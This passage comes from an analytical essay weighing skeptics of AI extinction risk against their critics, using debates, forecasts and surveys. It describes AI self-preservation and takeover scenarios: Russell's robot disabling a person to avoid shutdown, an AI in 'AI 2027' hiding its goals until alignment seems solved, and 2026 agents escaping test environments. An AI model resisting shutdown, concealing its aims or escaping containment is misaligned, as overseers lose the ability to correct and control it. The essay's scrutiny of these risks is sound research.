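Pinker also argues that predictions of doom do harm. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he blames false alarms for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which followed an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also thinks that exotic dangers draw attention away from climate change and nuclear war. The worst danger, in his view, is that people who believe humanity is finished will stop trying to save it.

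His evidence is a 2013 survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Pinker reports that most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that the outlook was so grim that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. But about half of all respondents agreed with that statement, so the pessimists may not have differed much from the rest. Almost 80% of the whole sample also agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a grim outlook makes people give up.

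The survey has other limits as support for Pinker's claim. Respondents answered only once, so the results can't show whether warnings made them withdraw or whether withdrawn people tend to expect the worst. The questions also covered threats in general rather than warnings of AI extinction. Fatalism is a reason to describe a danger carefully, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is, and Pinker concedes in the same essay that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real."

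Pinker's better example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers everywhere would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing happened. The programmers took the credit, but Pinker notes that many countries and small businesses had done nothing to prepare and had no trouble either. That comparison is evidence that the danger was small. He thinks the fear of annihilation by AI is the same kind of fear, but he has no similar comparison to support that. The Y2K example shows that technical experts can frighten themselves and everybody else, but we can't conclude from it that they are doing so now.

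### Torres on Pinker's scholarship

Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, answered the chapter almost sentence by sentence in 2018 and wrote a shorter attack for the magazine Salon in January 2019. Torres's main complaints were that Pinker took quotations out of context and that he attacked weak versions of his opponents' views, hardly citing anyone who studied the subject. According to Torres, at least two of the quotations came from sources that supported the opposite view. Häggström, who had written a paper with Torres, called the longer critique "crushing".

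Torres also came close to accusing Pinker of absurdity bias. The chapter lists killer nanobots, robots that enslave people and teenagers brewing viruses. Torres reminded readers that how crazy a risk sounds has no bearing on whether it is real. For example, the claim that one species can turn into another sounds crazy to people who have never heard the evidence for it.

Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog. He suggested that Torres was trying to build a career on warnings about AI, and that a book dismissing those warnings threatened that career. That might give Torres a reason to look for mistakes, but Torres could still be right about the quotations. Even then, the misquotations wouldn't show that the book's conclusion is wrong. The complaint that Pinker answered weak versions of opposing arguments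 matters more. It is a fairer criticism of his argument about domination than of his other arguments, since some proponents did use the paper-clip story.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

By 2023 Pinker's tone had hardened. In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from psychology, evolutionary biology and "real AI", and complained that participants added one dubious assumption to another. In 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined on 26 September, saying that such debates reward zingers, and offered four written arguments instead. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

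Pinker's first argument was that doomers imagine a single scale of intelligence running from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His 2019 essay compares the imagined superintelligence to Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the position and motion of every particle and so can calculate the future.

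Alexander also argues that a general factor of intelligence is real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says the pattern holds across generations of AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each.

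These correlations are a good reason to expect that a better model will be better at many things at once. They don't imply that intelligence can solve every problem, and Pinker is right that some knowledge requires waiting for an experiment to finish. But Alexander's argument doesn't require omniscience, because a machine could know far less than Laplace's demon and still know far more than its operators. Most of this part of the dispute is about concepts, and Pinker's objection works only against someone who thinks an AI could know everything.

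**Whether AI would keep improving.** Pinker and Alexander disagreed about the facts here. In 2022 they discussed language models by email with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one blunder, GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after a third was added to two. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would still make such mistakes. In 2023 Pinker noted that a chatbot couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and later models handled far harder problems. Alexander was right about this, and Pinker's 2019 description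 of AI as confined to tasks that need no step-by-step or abstract reasoning is now badly out of date.

**Whether AI would depend on people.** In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) judges the later rounds of the debate in Rand's voice. According to Robbins, Pinker still regards AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. Their disagreement is partly about what will happen in politics and business. The Protection Pinker describes lasts only as long as people keep running the factories and power stations, and companies have an obvious reason to automate both.

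Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". In 2018 he made the argument more carefully, saying that a probability for an unrepeatable event expresses someone's confidence. That is fair, but it also applies to confident dismissals. If nobody can measure the chance, calling the danger "preposterous" has no firmer basis than putting it at 25%.

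Pinker opens his November essay by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, infects almost everyone with biological weapons, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker then observes that, by Alexander's odds, extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The quotation and the comparison make extinction seem outlandish, but neither gives a reason why it couldn't happen. As the Linda experiment would suggest, a story this detailed is bound to be improbable, but Alexander's estimate covers every way that AI might kill everyone.

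The scenario also differs from the story that Pinker finds self-refuting. Its AI understands people very well and doesn't act until "it looks like alignment was solved", meaning that its makers believe its goals match theirs. Pinker can't answer the scenario by pointing out that a clever machine wouldn't misread its instructions. He would have to show that a machine is unlikely to acquire such a goal, or that people would catch it in time.

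Alexander makes this kind of appeal too. He wrote that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words aloud on a stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker made "Really? Really?" the heading of the section that quotes *AI 2027*. Both men also gave arguments, and they apparently agree on more than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, both accept that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, though Alexander wants limits on computing power and Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they do.

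### LeCun's verdicts and his reasons

LeCun has been at least as dismissive as Pinker. He called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, and in October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI soon becoming powerful enough to endanger us were "complete B.S." In the Fortune headline of 1 October 2026, he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, but in Forlini's article he uses that phrase about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, which he blames on bad design. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction, as Park (2026) reported in the Korean news story *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*.

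LeCun's main reason is the same as Pinker's. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and that machines will lack it unless we build it in. When he posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with a small mathematical example. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is above zero and pressing the button carries no penalty, the plan that earns the most reward includes pressing it, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

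LeCun answered that the example mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives with no safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, pressed him, and he gave more specific replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would include terms in the objective that penalize harm, and could add more when something unforeseen went wrong.
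- Any machine is physically vulnerable, and a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, because specialists beat generalists.

These arguments are better than LeCun's one-line verdicts. He accepted that a badly specified robot might protect itself in order to fetch coffee, but argued that engineers wouldn't build one or could stop it. That moves the dispute from psychology to engineering, where his answers are uneven. The point that an errand ends doesn't apply to continuing tasks such as running a company or a power grid. Adding a penalty later works if the machine lets people do it, but a machine that pursues only its present objective has a reason to resist both that change and being switched off. The claim about specialists is true of chess programs, but nobody knows whether it is true of a contest between a superintelligence and its guard.

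LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, and much of it was about each other's conduct. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that was already hurting people, and Yudkowsky replied that it was silly to push AI past human intelligence and claim to be risking nobody's life. LeCun also proposed building systems that choose their actions by optimizing explicit objectives while they run, which he said would guarantee that their behavior matched the objectives. People would then have to match the objectives to human values, and he thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how hard that was. Most of Yudkowsky's case is that this step is very hard, so the plan doesn't resolve their main disagreement.

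In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that because AI advances gradually in many fields, one with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule us. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice faults, and it is a fair objection to scenarios in which AI takes over within days. But people could still slowly give up control of systems they had come to depend on. The comparison with jets also assumes that engineers understand what they have built. A jet's designers know what each part is for, while the developers of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, train its behavior without specifying most of what goes on inside.

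He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Software development is a large exception, since people build AI by writing software.

LeCun has long argued that LLMs are a dead end for human-level intelligence because they learn from text and don't understand the physical world well enough. Park quotes him calling for a completely new kind of system that predicts what to do next and can handle tasks it never trained for. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one. His argument is about which route leads to advanced AI, though people often hear it as reassurance. If LeCun is right, advanced AI may arrive later than the makers of chatbots expect, and it will pursue explicit objectives by predicting the results of its actions, as Russell's coffee robot does.

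## What predictions, events, surveys and experiments show

A claim that a danger is remote can be proved wrong only if it includes a date, and Brooks has dated many of his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050, when he will be 95.

### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks gives each of his predictions a label. "NET 2032" means no earlier than 2032, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. Electric cars made up less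 than 8.5% of sales in 2025.

Brooks's predictions about self-driving cars were more accurate than the industry's. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made about the cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

Brooks's labels made it easier for his predictions to be right. A NET ("no earlier than") prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so it can't fail if the event never happens. Only one of the 18 entries in his table on cars includes a BY date, by which he expected the event to have happened.

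Brooks predicted that an agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the key paper. He counts LLMs as a success for this prediction, since they took off in 2023 and grew out of a paper from June 2017, but admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs". His scoring is a little generous, because LLMs are deep learning on a much larger scale rather than something beyond it.

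Brooks's most disputable grading of his own predictions concerns driverless taxis. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, already offers something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

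Brooks can reasonably argue that his prediction holds, because in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input, and Waymo's cars do depend on people. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests backed up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. But an independent judge could also fairly call the prediction wrong by eight years, because passengers can now hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which is what most people would have taken the prediction to mean.

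In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks relaxed the rule for a related prediction, that driverless taxis wouldn't serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts services that use remote helpers. This put the prediction at little risk, since Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He didn't apply the relaxed rule to his 2032 prediction, which would fail under it.

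Brooks says he was predicting the speed of research, hype, deployment and economic change. His tables contain no forecast about existential risk. In the closest entries, he predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and that none in his lifetime will have a six-year-old's understanding that humans exist. His record is good evidence that new machines spread slowly, which supports his argument that people would have time to adjust. It is weaker evidence about software, because a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day.

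### Ng's centuries and LeCun's "never"

It is too early to judge Ng's 2015 guess that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He argued that human-level AI needed new ideas, and pointed to poor machine translation as evidence. An important new idea came two years later, in the paper that led to LLMs, which now translate well. Ng was right that something was missing, but his argument is now weaker support for a long wait, because a missing idea can be found within a few years.

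Most forecasters now expect a much shorter wait for AGI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

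The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

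LeCun went further than Ng and predicted what LLMs would never do. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. By 2023 chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object. Brooks notes that no robot can yet find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, and LeCun could reply that describing a table correctly isn't the same as understanding one, but he chose the example himself as something that text couldn't teach.

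LeCun's newer forecast is more careful. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He said that within five years we might "at the very best" be convinced that we were on a good path to human-level AI, a forecast that can be checked in 2031. His view isn't unusual. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert on the institute's panel gave it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

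Fast progress weakens the argument that the danger is too far off to work on, since it leaves less time for safety research. But it doesn't show that extinction is likely, because a very capable system might have acceptable goals, or people might be able to stop it.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The question also covers disasters far short of extinction, so the experts' estimates for extinction alone should be lower.

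### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. LeCun blames poor design and calls the incidents "totally preventable". Proponents of the existential risk argument see them as early examples of instrumental goals. Both could be right, because a preventable incident can still show what an agent does when a barrier is weak.

LeCun's explanation that the escapes were preventable will look right if better barriers stop them even as the systems become more capable, but it will offer little reassurance if they continue after the repairs. The incidents already weaken Pinker's picture of a rogue AI as an impotent brain in a vat, since a system that can break into other computers can act beyond its own. They don't show that any system wanted lasting control, or could have kept control once people tried to stop it.

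LeCun and Brooks both accept that current systems need restraint. In the lecture at Brown, LeCun complained that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which he said "might be dangerous". Brooks expects that LLMs will need "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", which he says nobody has invented yet for most applications. They differ from those who warn of existential risk mainly over how bad a failure could be.

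### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Katja Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered a version of the extinction question that began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covered similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very large numbers.

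The survey's median of 5% is 500,000 times Ng's estimate of one in ten million, and at least 500 times LeCun's, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists as below 0.01%. The comparison with Ng isn't exact, because his figure covers only extinction within a century. But the survey also had a version limited to the next hundred years, and every version had a median of 5% or 10%.

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can matter a great deal, as the audience at the Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace for the group that runs the survey, gives good reasons to think the bias was much smaller among the researchers. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought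 little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

That last check eases concerns about bias more than concerns about expertise. Someone who has hardly considered a question may say 5% just to mean "unlikely". The survey is good evidence against the claim that people who know AI don't take extinction seriously, but weak evidence that the true probability is near 5%. Brooks's point about experts' poor record at predicting AI also applies to this survey.

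Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for proponents' argument about instrumental goals. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

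Some experts may therefore dismiss the risk because they haven't come across the main argument for it. The reverse is also possible, since someone who finds the subject silly is unlikely to read about it. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain Pinker's or LeCun's skepticism, because Häggström and Russell explained the argument to them directly.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debate it for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were 11 experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls,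 and looked for events that would change their minds if they happened before 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
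| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups barely moved toward each other, and some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

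The skeptics and the concerned group also agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would surpass people at everything that matters, how likely it was to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. One skeptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group replied that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of using the planet's resources.

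Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter, when so many large mammals had died out after humans arrived. The skeptics also thought a long series of things had to go wrong for humanity to perish, while the concerned group thought humanity's survival depended on a long series of things going right.

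This is the closest any of these studies comes to the absurdity heuristic, which is rejecting an idea because it sounds strange. Relying on humanity's long survival is different, because that survival is real evidence. But all of that evidence comes from a world without smarter machines, and Yudkowsky warns against relying on the past when conditions change that much. The concerned group also argued by analogy, comparing AI systems to Stone Age hunters, though the two are not very similar.

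The skeptical forecasters were far less dismissive than Ng, Brooks, Pinker or LeCun. Their final median estimate was 12,000 times Ng's. Many considered their numbers worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

They also said what would make them more worried. The most useful test was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. If it happened, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The 2026 incidents don't by themselves meet this test, but they are closer than any theoretical argument to the real-world demonstrations that skeptics wanted.

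A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the skeptics' refusal to change their views was strong evidence, because a long argument about the future that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas people who work on AI safety would have to give up the belief that their work is among the most important in history.

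This would be more convincing if the superforecasters had been better at predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked answers to 38 short-term questions from a 2022 contest with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. These results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' judgment on this subject, though they don't show that either group underestimated the risk.

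### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Ng and Pinker complain that talk of extinction distracts from more pressing problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

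The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is some support for Ng and Pinker, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

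This experiment is decent evidence against the idea that frightening stories make people worry less about other problems. But the participants answered right after reading five headlines, while Ng's complaint in 2023 was about politicians' priorities and students' career choices. Years of warnings could affect those even if a few headlines don't change what members of the public worry about.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people think AI risk is less likely because it sounds strange. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closest. They tested messages about AI and looked at why warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action. They discuss people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. Any of these could make someone ignore a warning without finding it absurd.

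A direct test of the absurdity heuristic would give two groups the same argument and evidence, one in the language of science fiction and the other in the language of an engineering report, and ask both for a probability. Without such a test, the existing results are hard to interpret. Hoes and Gilardi found that people consider existential risks from AI much less likely than immediate ones. People might do so because extinction sounds absurd, or because they sensibly judge it less likely than biased software.
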